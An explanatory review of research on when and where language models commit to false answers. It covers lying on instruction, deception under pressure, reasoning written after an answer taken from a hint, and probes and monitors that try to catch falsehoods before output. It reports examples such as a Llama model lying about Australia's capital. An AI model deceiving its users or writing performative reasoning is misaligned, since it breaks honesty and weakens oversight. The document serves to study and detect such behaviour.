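# When a language model commits to a falsehood during generation

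## What does it mean for a language model to commit to a falsehood?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. A model may write something false because it has its facts wrong, or it may give a false answer to a question that it answers correctly when asked plainly. The falsehood appears at a particular token, but the computation that produces it starts earlier. Commitment is the point after which the eventual answer is settled. Researchers want to locate this point to understand how models lie and make mistakes, and to help monitors stop false statements before anyone reads them, which is possible only if some sign of the falsehood exists before the model writes it.

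In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, to lie and asked it for the capital of Australia in one word. The model answered "Melbourne", although the right answer was available inside it. Readings of its internal state showed "Canberra" at the question mark, then a few wrong cities, including Sydney, before "Melbourne" came out. The model may have committed to "Melbourne" as it processed the word "lie", in some layer of the computation just before the answer, or only when the software picked "Melbourne" from a set of candidates that still included "Sydney". Choosing between these possibilities requires knowing how a language model generates text.

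### From prompt to token

The model first splits the prompt into tokens. Common words usually need one, while "Colosseum" takes four in a larger Llama model, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note in *PatchLens* (2026). Each token becomes a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and a stack of layers then revises the vectors one layer at a time. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers. Within a layer, a component called attention lets each token position draw on information from earlier positions, never later ones, and a small neural network called an MLP then works on each position by itself. Both add their output to what was already there:

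hidden state after this layer = hidden state before it + attention output + MLP output

A hidden state is the vector at one token position and one layer. Each layer adds to this vector, so the hidden state at layer 15 is the starting vector plus what fifteen layers have added. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this running sum as a shared channel through which the model's parts exchange information.

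After the last layer, the model turns the final hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. A decoding method then picks one token. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt yields the same text every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, usually with two adjustments. Temperature divides the scores before they become probabilities, and a value below 1 shifts probability towards the likelier tokens. Top-p limits the draw to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities total at least p. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, a study of deception in written-out reasoning, used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9. The chosen token is added to the end of the text, and the model runs again on the longer text.

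Each time a language model runs to produce a token, it uses only its fixed weights and the text so far. The same text therefore gives the same hidden states and the same probabilities, and only the sampling of the token is random. If a model has in some sense decided on a lie by its tenth token, then the weights, the prompt and those ten tokens already determine that decision.

The point at which a language model commits to a falsehood can be located by layer and by position in the text. A 32-layer model runs from layer 1 to layer 32 to produce each token, then starts again at layer 1 for the next. Lincroft and colleagues' interface shows this as a grid, with layers along one side and token positions along the other, and a falsehood might become settled at any cell. "At layer 15" and "at the fourth word" therefore answer different questions. The prompt has positions too, so an answer can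 be settled before the model has written anything. If the model replies with only one word, such as "Melbourne", all the positions at which it could commit to that answer are in the prompt. A model that reasons for two pages first has thousands of positions at which it might commit.

### Lies, errors and what a model believes

Whether "Melbourne" was a lie depends on the definition. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) calls a statement a lie if it differs from what the model believes and the model intends the listener to accept it. The benchmark measures accuracy separately, by comparing the model's beliefs with the facts. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to hold more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest under pressure (−0.60).

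A hallucination is a false statement that a model makes without any instruction or incentive to mislead, often because it has no true answer to give. Huan and colleagues distinguish hallucination from lying by measuring two error rates. The first, the hallucination rate, is how often a model answers wrongly when given only the question. The second is how often it answers wrongly when it also has a reason to lie. On questions where the hallucination rate is close to zero, the second rate measures lying.

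"Melbourne" deceived nobody, because the user asked for a falsehood. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) reserves the term "strategic deception" for systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to bring something about. It questions whether playing a dishonest character qualifies, since an actor on stage says false things without trying to fool the audience. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) uses a broader definition, under which a model lies when it makes a false statement that it believes to be false, whatever its intent. This definition is more workable for questions of timing, because belief is easier to check than intent and because it includes instructed lies, which are the easiest way to collect many lies of a known kind. However, findings about instructed lies may not hold for lies that nobody asked for.

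*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) defines a "knowing falsehood" by the model's belief alone. If a model wrongly believes that Sydney is Australia's capital and says "Canberra" when told to lie, it has produced a knowing falsehood, even though the answer is true. This is not a lie under Cooney and colleagues' definition, which also requires the statement to be false.

A misleading truth can serve strategic deception without being a lie or a knowing falsehood. A car seller who praises the new tyres but doesn't mention the cracked engine block has said nothing false. The research group EleutherAI, which entered a lie-detection contest in July 2026, lists omission and distorted reporting among the forms of deception that are harder to label and detect. Merrill and Srivastava count concealment as deceptive in one of their five test scenarios, so their results cover more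 than lying.

To show that a model is lying, researchers need evidence that it holds the true answer, which they usually get by asking it repeatedly when it has no reason to lie. Ren and colleagues ask the same question three times without pressure and, for yes-or-no matters, add two indirect questions. If the replies disagree, they record that the model has no belief and don't count anything it says on the matter as a lie. Cooney and colleagues keep only the trivia questions that a model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. Hollinsworth and colleagues also accept evidence that the fact appears in the model's context, for instance in the output of a tool it has just used, or that the model could not have done well in training without learning it.

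These checks can fail, because a model may hold a belief in one context but not in another. Smith and colleagues told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, and then found it very hard to talk Gemini out of the claim. "I am Qwen" then looks more like a changed belief than a lie, even though Gemini gives a different answer without that prompt. Fine-tuning, which means further training on chosen examples, raises the same doubt. A model trained to call the sky green may have come to believe it, or may have learned to say it without believing it. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that had been trained to hide something, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. This is less of a concern when a model is told to lie about Australia's capital, since the instruction gives it no new evidence about the right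 answer. But any claim to have identified when a model lied depends on the belief check, because without one, the model may simply have got a fact wrong at that moment.

### Tools for reading and changing hidden states

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from hidden states. To train one for truth, they might collect hidden states from a thousand true and a thousand false statements, then fit a weighted sum of each hidden state's numbers that is high for one group and low for the other. The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, called a truth direction. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) give the examples "2 + 2 = 4" and "The capital city of France is Rome", which fall on opposite sides of the plane dividing true from false. They suggest that truth directions arise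 because false statements tend to appear together. In a collection of news articles, two event descriptions from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance, so keeping track of truth helps a model predict the next words. Scores from one probe, taken token by token or layer by layer, form a probe trajectory. A high score shows that the information is present, but Barez and colleagues caution that it may be left over from earlier processing and have no effect on what the model writes.

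The logit lens needs no training. It takes the step that normally turns the last layer's hidden state into token probabilities and applies it to a middle layer, which gives a rough idea of what the model would write if computation stopped there. The "Canberra" inside the lying Llama model was a logit-lens reading. The method assumes that middle layers store information in the same format as the last one, but early layers often do not. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth? (2025)*, rare tokens dominate the early readings, probably because the vocabulary contains so many of them. A refinement called the tuned lens trains a correction for each layer so that its reading matches the final output. This helps with the difference in format, but it can obscure when the model reaches its answer, because a reading trained to resemble the final output can hide the intermediate steps. The newer Jacobian lens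 estimates how a hidden state influences the model's output at its own position and at later ones, but its readings are also poor in early layers.

Activation patching tests whether a hidden state causes a model's output. Lincroft and colleagues explain it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher saves a hidden state from the first run, then substitutes it at the same layer and position in the second. If the model now answers "Paris" where it would have answered "Rome", that one hidden state was enough to change the answer. If nothing changes, the relevant information is elsewhere. To study a lie, one can copy hidden states from a run with an honest instruction into a run with a lying one, and see which ones restore the answer "Canberra".

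Steering also changes hidden states, but it adds a general-purpose direction instead of copying in states from a particular run. Huan and colleagues built 200 pairs of prompts, one asking for the truth and the other for a lie, and extracted the main direction along which the hidden states differed. They then added a multiple of this direction at layers 10 to 15 as the model generated its answer. The share of honest answers rose from 20% to 60%, even though the prompt still told the model to lie. Subtracting the direction instead reduced the share to zero.

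### Three meanings of "settled"

Researchers use "commitment" to mean several different things. *Confidently Deceptive (2026)* uses it for how firmly a model reports that it could defend an answer, which has nothing to do with timing. When the question is about timing, the term has three main possible meanings.

In the loosest sense, a model has committed to a falsehood once a probe or a lens can recover its eventual answer from the hidden states before the answer appears in the text. This definition depends on the instrument, since a better probe may find the answer earlier. The model may also still be able to give a different answer after a probe can predict the eventual one.

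Commitment can also mean that the model's own preference has stopped changing. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) study questions with two possible answers. At each token before the answer appears, they compute how likely the model is to write each answer next. The model commits at the first token where its eventual answer leads by a clear margin and after which that answer stays ahead, by any amount, until it appears. This method uses the model's own probabilities, so it doesn't need a probe. It does need a short list of possible answers in fixed wordings, and it works only after the text is complete, because researchers must check that the lead never reversed. It tracks the answer the model eventually gives, right or wrong, so it can locate the commitment to an honest error as well as to a lie.

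Commitment can also mean that all likely continuations lead to the falsehood. Merrill and Srivastava fix the text up to the end of some sentence, have the model continue it 50 times, and count how many continuations end in deception. If 25 do, the model could still go either way, but if 49 do, it is very likely to deceive. Researchers have to choose what count qualifies as commitment. Resampling requires random draws. Zhang and colleagues point out that under greedy decoding, a rerun from any midpoint reproduces the same ending, so getting the same answer each time doesn't show when the model settled on it.

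These measures can give different times for the same falsehood. Suppose the Llama model, still instructed to lie, had to write a paragraph about Australia before naming the capital. A probe might show from the end of the prompt that the answer will be false. The preference between "Melbourne" and "Sydney" could still change back and forth for several sentences, because the model can settle on naming a false city before it settles on which one. Resampling, even from the last word before the name, might still produce a few continuations in which the model names Canberra. The order could also be reversed. With a firm enough instruction, resampling might produce no honest continuations even from the first token, while the available probes detect nothing until later.

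The measures also differ in whether they can locate commitment by layer as well as by token position. A probe or a lens can do both because it works at any layer and position. Zhang and colleagues' preference score and Merrill and Srivastava's resampling both use the model's output, which exists only after the last layer, so they can locate commitment only by position. A claim that a lie forms at layer 15 therefore has to rest on readings of hidden states or on interventions such as patching.

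## How can the moment of commitment be measured?

When a question has only a few possible answers, the probabilities a language model assigns to them can show when it settles on one. Zhang and colleagues tested this by asking Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, whether four numbers add up to an even total. The model had to fill in a five-line template with two partial sums, the total, the word "even" or "odd", and finally "Verdict: yes" or "Verdict: no". Its preference can form during the roughly 40 tokens it writes before the verdict.

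### Scoring the possible answers

At every token before the verdict, Zhang and colleagues compute how likely the model is to write each complete answer next. "Verdict: yes" takes several tokens, so they add up the logarithms of the tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it. If an answer has several accepted phrasings, they first sum the probabilities of the phrasings and then take the logarithm. This gives a score S for each answer, and the difference between the two scores is the log-odds:

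δ = S(yes) − S(no)

δ is positive when the model is more likely to write the "yes" phrase than the "no" phrase, and negative when the reverse is true. At δ = 2, the "yes" phrase is about 7.4 times as likely, which gives "yes" a probability of 0.881 if those are the only two options. In the middle of a sum, both phrases are very unlikely to come next, because the template calls for a number there. But δ depends only on the ratio of their probabilities, so it still shows which answer the model would favour if it gave its verdict at that point.

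Answer onset is the first token at which a parser can read the answer. The parser here is a simple program that looks for the verdict line. Commitment time is the earliest token before onset at which δ favours the model's eventual answer, has magnitude at least γ, and does not change sign again before onset. The lead is the number of tokens from commitment to onset.

Suppose a model writes "yes" at token 8, and γ is 2. Before that, δ takes these values:

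| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ | −0.5 | 1.2 | 2.3 | −0.4 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| Probability of "yes" | 0.38 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

δ passes the threshold at token 3 but turns negative at token 4, so the model has not yet committed at token 3. The model prefers "yes" from token 5 onward, but the margin at token 5 is only 1.6, which is below the threshold. Commitment therefore comes at token 6, and the lead is 8 − 6 = 2 tokens.

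Zhang and colleagues used γ = 2 and greedy decoding in four versions of the task. Three were about even totals, with different prompts or answer words, and in the fourth the model had to say whether one sum was larger than another. They later repeated all four with stricter control of the output format.

| Task | Trials | Accuracy | Mean onset (token) | Mean lead (tokens) | Mean lead in the stricter rerun |
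|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even total, original template | 96 | 100% | 43.1 | 17.4 | 3.5 |
| Even total, reworded prompt | 96 | 100% | 53.8 | 19.7 | 4.7 |
| Even total, "affirmative" or "negative" | 96 | 100% | 41.3 | 17.2 | 4.2 |
| Comparison of two sums | 64 | 84.4% | 36.6 | 31.1 | 13.7 |

The preference settled before the verdict in almost every trial, and mean leads in the main runs were still 14 to 21 tokens when γ was raised to 8. But the length of the lead depends heavily on the template. In the original template, the fourth line already contains "even" or "odd", so a person could work out the verdict before the parser finds it. A lead of 3.5 tokens may cover little more than the label "Verdict:". Leads are probably longer in the comparison task because the prompt alone often allows a good guess at which of two sums is larger. Whether a total is even is harder to guess, since a single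 odd number changes the answer.

The model got ten of the 64 comparisons wrong. In eight of those ten, it met the criteria for commitment to its wrong answer, with a mean lead of 18.6 tokens. These were honest errors, since nobody had asked the model to mislead. But a lie the model had already settled on could produce the same curve, because the log-odds track the answer the model is about to give, whether or not it is true.

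The method also depends on the choice of phrasings. When Zhang and colleagues scored the bare words "yes" and "no" instead of whole verdict lines, the favoured answer stayed the same at 89% to 100% of the positions they checked, depending on the task. The choice matters more for lies that can be worded in many ways. If a model is told to name a false capital for Australia, one could add up the probabilities of a list of false cities and compare the total with Canberra's. This would measure when the model decides to lie separately from when it chooses a city, but only if the list includes the cities the model is likely to name.

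### Live and retrospective timing

A monitor running as the model writes cannot use this definition of commitment, because the definition depends on later tokens. In the example above, a monitor that fires at the first δ above 2 would fire at token 3, just before the preference reverses. The readings at tokens 3 and 6 are almost the same, 2.3 and 2.4, and only the later tokens show that the first preference was temporary and the second lasted. A stricter rule could also require three readings in a row with the same sign. It would fire at token 7, which avoids the false alarm but leaves only one token before the answer.

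Zhang and colleagues tried a rule of this kind, which fired once the absolute value of δ was at least 2 and the last three available readings had the same sign. In the original template, it fired almost immediately, when few earlier readings existed, and predicted the final answer correctly only 52% of the time. The model often strongly preferred one answer before it had added anything up, and that preference was no better than a guess. On the comparison task, where preferences reversed less often, the same rule was right 95% of the time.

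Rules tuned on examples from the same template did much better. In the stricter rerun, they predicted the final answer in 90% to 100% of new trials, on average 6 to 18 tokens before onset. They applied only after the model had generated a set fraction of its response, between 35% and 75% depending on the task. That fraction is easy to estimate in a five-line template, but the length of an ordinary response isn't known in advance.

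### Why rerunning a deterministic model proves nothing

Under greedy decoding, a model restarted partway through its text always reaches the same answer. If it is restarted after ten tokens, the most likely eleventh token is the one it chose before, so the twelfth is also the same, and so on to the end. Zhang and colleagues prove this formally.

Greedy decoding gives the same answer on every rerun, even when another answer was almost as likely. If "yes" has a probability of 50.1% and "no" 49.9% when the verdict is due, it always writes "yes". Reruns from the first token would therefore make the answer look fixed from the start. An informative test has to compare the chosen answer with its alternatives, as δ does, or change how the text continues, for instance by sampling at random or making the model answer early.

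*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) notes that some commercial services may give varying outputs even at temperature 0. If a rerun on such a service ends differently, that doesn't show that the model was undecided, since the variation may come from the software that runs the model.

### Forcing an early answer

Researchers can also cut a model's reasoning short and make it answer immediately. In *Self-Commitment Latency*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used these forced answers to look for models that take an answer from a hint and then write out reasoning as if they had worked it out. They gave Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct the first 50 test problems from GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems. The model solved each problem twice, once normally and once with the correct answer in the prompt as a hint.

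The researchers then cut each piece of reasoning off at 30-token intervals. At each cut they added a request for the answer and sampled five short replies at temperature 0.7. They compared the replies with the model's own final answer, so the method doesn't need to know the right one. This gives a commitment curve:

c(t) = share of forced answers after t tokens that match the final answer

The first-crossing time is the earliest cut at which c(t) reaches 0.8, or four of the five replies, expressed as a fraction of the full reasoning. Its median was 0.727 without a hint and 0.032 with one, so the hinted model could usually give its final answer almost from the start. The normal run crossed later than the hinted run on 43 of the 50 problems. The AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen normal run crosses later than a randomly chosen hinted one, was 0.878, compared with 0.5 for guessing.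 It rose to 0.931 on the 40 problems that the model solved both with and without the hint, so the method was not just detecting mistakes.

Honest and dishonest reasoning differed in how late c(t) rose. Shen and colleagues had originally expected c(t) to fall in places during honest reasoning, as the model revised its guesses, but a score based on these falls had an AUROC of 0.520, barely better than chance.

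The hint stayed in the prompt when the researchers forced the early answers. A high c(t) therefore shows that the model can give its final answer from the context available at that point, perhaps by copying the hint, but not that it would have kept that answer through the rest of its reasoning. The study also contains no lies, because the hints were correct.

First-crossing time is also less strict than Zhang and colleagues' commitment time, because the curve may fall again after it crosses. With only five replies per cut, the curve can also cross by chance. If the true match rate were 50%, four or more of the five replies would match about 19% of the time. Over ten independent cuts, the chance of at least one such crossing would be 87%. This probably had little effect on the maths results, since most curves jumped directly from low to high and the AUROC hardly changed for any threshold from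 0.5 to 1. It would matter more for a model whose match rate stayed between low and high over many cuts.

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, use a stricter, retrospective measure. They force an answer after every sentence and find the last point at which it changes. Averaged over four kinds of task, their main model, Qwen3-4B, changed its answer in only 32% of queries and wrote 760 more tokens of reasoning after the last change. Many changes were brief. On multiple-choice questions the model switched 3.6 times on average, but only 0.6 times when answers that did not last for several sentences in a row were ignored. This filter uses only past text, so a monitor could apply it during generation, though it would detect each real change a few sentences late.

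A model can give the same answer repeatedly and still change it before it finishes reasoning. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) report that a model working on a maths problem gave the wrong answer, 37, ten times in a row when forced to answer early. When allowed to finish, it reached the correct answer, 46. Across 1,500 runs of the same model, they looked for the first point at which three forced answers in a row agreed and the text showed no hesitation. The answers at that point were right 50.5% of the time, compared with 90.7% for completed runs.

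Mo and colleagues also asked for the answer in two wordings at the same point in the text. In the first tenth of the reasoning, the two wordings produced different answers 54% of the time, compared with 16% in the final third. Many early answers therefore exist only because the researchers asked for one. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, a 2026 study of models that predict events, answers forced without any reasoning matched the model's most common free answer on 67% of questions. For the other third, the match rate doesn't show whether reasoning changed an answer the model had already settled on or the forced answer was a placeholder.

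The timing also depends on how researchers define commitment. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-20b move through a small maze and forced it to choose one of four directions at many points in its reasoning. They counted it as committed once its preferred direction stopped changing, which happened at a median of 49% of the way through its reasoning. When the model later stated a clear choice in its text, it did so a median of 523 tokens after commitment. Its preference changed six times on average before settling, and they describe the process as gradual.

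Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, studied the same model on maths, logic and science problems and reported a sharp transition. They place commitment at the sentence that most raises the model's confidence in a forced answer. On maths problems, this rise was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest. The commitment point fell 43% to 68% of the way through the reasoning, much as in the maze. But every text has a largest rise, so this method finds a commitment point even when confidence grows slowly. The researchers also left out cases in which reasoning added little confidence, which favours clear jumps. The tasks differ as well, so the two studies don't settle whether commitment is usually sudden.

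A stricter definition puts commitment later. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) counts a model as committed only once its forced answer is correct and stays correct at every later point. This happened mostly near the end of the reasoning, although the models could often answer correctly from the prompt alone. Unlike the log-odds, this measure counts only correct answers, so it cannot detect commitment to a falsehood.

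### Resampling and probes

Unlike a forced answer, resampling lets the model finish in its own way and correct itself, so it measures where the text is likely to lead. It also takes far more computation. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) generated 1.77 billion tokens to analyse 100 multiple-choice questions with two 8-billion-parameter models, and Merrill and Srivastava needed 91.5 billion tokens for their study of deception.

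Too few continuations can produce false turning points. Bigelow and colleagues confirmed that the noise shrinks with the square root of the number of continuations. If half of all continuations would end in a lie, the estimate has a standard error of 22 percentage points with five continuations, 7 with 50, and 1.6 with 1,000. With 1,000 continuations at every token, the curve in their example was smooth apart from a few sudden changes, which they call forking points. Checking less often saves money but can miss these points. With 30 continuations per check, the error near forking points more than doubled when they checked every 16 tokens instead of every four. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) had already used statistical tests for abrupt changes to find forking points, and *Forking Fast* adds smoothing between them, which improves estimates from small samples.

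Probes take much less compute to run, because they read hidden states that the model computes anyway. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final multiple-choice answer from its unfinished reasoning. Probes that read one token at a time did little better than chance, but probes that combined information from many tokens worked. On easier questions, these could often identify the answer well before another model reading the text could. However, any mistakes in a probe's training labels carry over into its predictions.

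Scalena and colleagues trained probes on labels from forced answers and tested them on maths problems. For gpt-oss-20b, the probe fired too early in 6% of cases and never missed the commitment point. For a Gemma model from Google, it fired too early in 16% and missed the point in 25%. Probes can also fail when the format changes. Zhang and colleagues could predict δ from hidden states with a correlation of 0.955 within the original template, but the correlation fell to about 0.44 on the reworded prompt when the training data did not include that wording.

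Different measures of timing can also rank models differently. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compares two across 56 combinations of model and test. One is the share of cases in which the model is confident of its answer by the midpoint of its reasoning. The other is how closely the time of internal commitment matches the time at which the answer appears in the text. The correlation between them was 0.048, close to zero. This is unsurprising because they measure different things, but it means that "this model commits early" tells readers little unless they know which measure was used.

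| Measure | What it measures | Cost | Characteristic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | Which listed answer the model favours at each token | Low to moderate: scores each phrasing at each token, and needs the model's probabilities | Depends on the chosen phrasings; a strong early preference may reverse |
| Forced answers | What the model answers if it has to stop reasoning now | Moderate: one or more short replies at each cut | Produces placeholders that the model would later have corrected |
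| Resampling | How often the text so far leads to each outcome | Very high: many full continuations from each point | Mistakes sampling noise for a turning point, or misses a real one between checks |
| Probes | Whether hidden states contain information about the eventual answer | Low once trained, but needs labelled examples and access to hidden states | Detects information before the answer is settled; may fail on new formats |

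## What happens across the layers when a model lies?

Three studies have examined a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as it followed instructions to lie. Together they show the rough order of what happens across its 32 layers between the question and the first word of a false answer.

### Candidate lies before the answer begins

After the user's question, the chat software adds a few fixed tokens that mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's reply. The model computes hidden states at these template tokens, and later positions can draw on them through attention. The software ignores the model's predictions at these tokens because the template already determines what comes next.

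Huan and colleagues used the logit lens and found the false cities "Sydney" and "Melbourne" at the template tokens, in the middle and late layers. At the position just before the template token "assistant", the model predicted "assistant" only in the last layer. They call this a rehearsal of the lie.

To test whether the lie depends on this rehearsal, the researchers switched off parts of the model by setting their outputs to zero, then scored its answers on 200 examples. A convincing lie scored 9, a less convincing one 6, gibberish 3 and the truth 0. The score fell sharply when they switched off the MLPs at the template tokens in layers up to about 15, and the model often told the truth instead. They also blocked attention between particular positions. This disrupted lying most when it stopped the template tokens from attending to the question's subject, such as "Australia", at around layer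 10, or to words such as "lie" at around layers 11 to 12. At the last position, which produces the first word of the answer, attention mattered most at around layer 13.

These results suggest that the model combines the subject with the instruction to lie at the template tokens, then moves the result to the last position. The same interventions did not show this pattern when the model answered truthfully. That the subject arrives before the instruction is less certain, because the researchers blocked attention in five neighbouring layers at a time. A result at "layer 10" covers layers 8 to 12, which overlap with the layers found for the instruction.

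Very few of the model's parts were essential for lying. Attention in each layer is split into 32 units called heads, for a total of 1,024 in the model. Huan and colleagues searched for the heads whose removal reduced lying most, using questions on which the model hallucinated less than 10% of the time and, when told to lie, did so more than 90% of the time. Switching off 12 heads reduced lying to the hallucination rate. When asked for made-up answers, the intact model called Jeff Bezos a line cook from New Orleans, but with 20 heads off it described him as the founder of Amazon.

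Those 12 heads may carry the instruction to the positions that need it without producing the lie themselves. Switching them off would then make the model answer as if nobody had told it to lie. Setting a head's output to zero may also disrupt the model in other ways, since a head rarely outputs exactly zero in normal use.

Activation patching avoids that problem because it uses values the model itself produces. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, copied the average output of attention heads from lying runs into honest ones. Most heads had little effect on their own. The few with a large effect were concentrated in layers 13 to 15, and copying a handful of them together produced most of the shift towards the wrong answer. Copying the same number of randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. Zeroing and patching therefore both point to a small set of heads in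 roughly the same layers.

### How the truth direction turns

Many researchers describe lying as a two-stage process in which the model works out the truth and then turns away from it. Exploratory work on Llama-2 chat models produced an early version of this account in 2024, under the name "iterative refinement". The work used simple scientific statements that the models judged correctly when told to be honest. When told to lie, Llama-2-70b-chat did so readily, for instance by confirming that the turtle is the fastest mammal. In the 7-billion-parameter version, honest and lying runs separated at around layers 8 to 9, and true and false statements separated at around layers 13 to 14. The direction from true to false then turned in the lying runs until it was opposite to the direction in the honest runs by about layer 19. In a 1.8-billion-parameter model that never lied, the directions under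 the two instructions stayed nearly parallel.

Yang and colleagues measured this turn in newer models. They gave a model true and false statements, such as "Antananarivo is a name of a country", and told it either to judge them honestly or to lie. For each instruction and layer, they averaged the hidden states for the true statements and for the false ones, and took the difference between the two averages as the truth direction. They then compared the honest and lying directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

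In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions were nearly parallel in the early layers where they could first be identified. They began to separate around layer 9, became perpendicular, and were almost opposite in the late layers. The model therefore seems to assess the statement in much the same way under both instructions before the instruction to lie changes the result.

The reversal in the final layers is partly a product of the task. A model that follows an instruction to lie writes "False" after a true statement and "True" after a false one, and its last layers have to prepare that word. A direction that separates true from false statements in those layers will largely separate the two output words, which swap when the model lies. The agreement in earlier layers is better evidence for the two-stage account, because the task does not require it.

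Yang and colleagues also looked for rotation in other tasks. In one, Alice and Bob face each other across a table with a plant on Alice's left, and the model has to say which side Bob sees it on. For this task, they compared left-right directions instead of truth directions. Their rotation score is the largest drop in cosine similarity from any layer in the first half of the model to any layer in the second half, so it runs from 0 to 2. To see what scores could arise by chance, they shuffled the labels 10,000 times and recalculated the score each time.

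| Task | Prompt wordings | Mean rotation score | Share of shuffles scoring at least as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying on instruction | 148 | 1.447 | under 0.01% |
| Taking another person's viewpoint | 20 | 1.402 | under 0.01% |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong opinion | 97 | 1.162 | 63.2% |
| Hallucination | 20 | 0.881 | 0.03% |

The viewpoint task produced almost as much rotation as lying, so rotation is not specific to deception. It may occur whenever a model must transform information before answering. The score for agreement with a wrong opinion is not evidence of rotation, because shuffled labels usually gave scores just as high.

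Yang and colleagues conclude that hallucination lacks this two-stage structure. Hallucination's score is the lowest of the four but still well above chance, so they rely mainly on other evidence. True and false statements separated less clearly when the model hallucinated, and their hidden states formed curves that a single direction describes poorly. That would make sense if the model has no stable knowledge to reverse. But the lying comparison used the same statements under two instructions, while the hallucination comparison used questions the model usually got right and different questions it usually got wrong, so some of the difference may come from the questions themselves.

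Averages over many statements can also hide what happens in a single run. Yang and colleagues tracked the hidden state's path in individual runs along three directions: from true to false statements, from honest to lying instructions, and from successful to failed lies. A classifier that used these paths distinguished honest answers, successful lies and failed lies with 90% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. Its accuracy was 77% on instructions with new wordings.

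When the model was instructed to lie but told the truth anyway, its path along the honest-to-lying direction still resembled that of a successful lie. This direction therefore tracks the instruction, regardless of what the model eventually answers. The honest and lying paths start to separate at around layer 9, but detecting this separation is not enough to show that the model has committed to a falsehood.

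### A timetable for one model

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, used a similar true-or-false task. They trained probes, at the last position before the answer, to predict whether the model would write "True" or "False". Accuracy peaked close to the halfway point in both models, at around layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 21 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B.

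They also used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The features produced by instructions to deceive and by honest instructions differed most at layer 16 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. Honest and neutral instructions produced very similar features throughout, with a cosine similarity above 0.95.

Long and colleagues suggest that the model keeps the facts intact and that later layers then favour the opposite word. Their probes alone cannot establish this. When a model always lies as instructed, its output is the reverse of the truth, so a probe can predict the output by detecting the truth and flipping the label. The probe could therefore be highly accurate at layer 14 whether the model had already prepared the lie there or had so far only represented the truth. Comparing the honest and lying directions, as Yang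 and colleagues did, helps to distinguish these cases.

All three studies used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so their results can be set side by side:

| Layer | What the researchers observed | Study |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Simple true and false statements begin to form separate groups | Long and colleagues |
| About 9 | Honest and lying runs begin to diverge | Yang and colleagues |
| About 10 | Template tokens draw on the subject of the question | Huan and colleagues |
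| 11–12 | Template tokens draw on the instruction to lie | Huan and colleagues |
| 13 | The last position draws on the template tokens | Huan and colleagues |
| 13–15 | Copying heads from lying runs has the most effect | Yang and colleagues |
| 14 | Probes best predict "True" or "False" | Long and colleagues |
| 16 | Features differ most between honest and deceptive instructions | Long and colleagues |
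| Late layers | Honest and lying truth directions are almost opposite | Yang and colleagues |

The tasks differ, so gaps of a layer or two mean little. But the table makes a strict version of "truth first, lie later" unlikely. The instruction to lie starts to have an effect at about the depth where the truth becomes readable, and well before probe accuracy peaks. The two processes overlap from about a quarter of the way to halfway through the model.

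The false answer may become readable at one layer while interventions can still change it at later ones, so the table also doesn't identify a single layer at which the lie is settled.

### Similar patterns without a lie

Hidden states can also follow different paths for right and wrong answers when nobody has told the model to lie. For *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) wrote 300 questions about finance, medicine and transport, such as whether a retired 68-year-old client should buy high-yield or treasury bonds. Each question had one right answer and one wrong answer, both a single token long. Marín appended the right answer in one run and the wrong one in another, then compared both with a run on the question alone.

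Marín tested six models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, appending either the right answer or the wrong one. The two answers moved the hidden state about equally far, but in different directions. The cosine similarity between the two movements fell from 1.00 at the start to between 0.65 and 0.80 in the middle layers. In late layers, the logit lens ranked the appended answer far above the other. When the wrong answer was appended, it outranked the right one by a ratio of about 11.5 to 1 at 85% of Llama-2 13B's depth.

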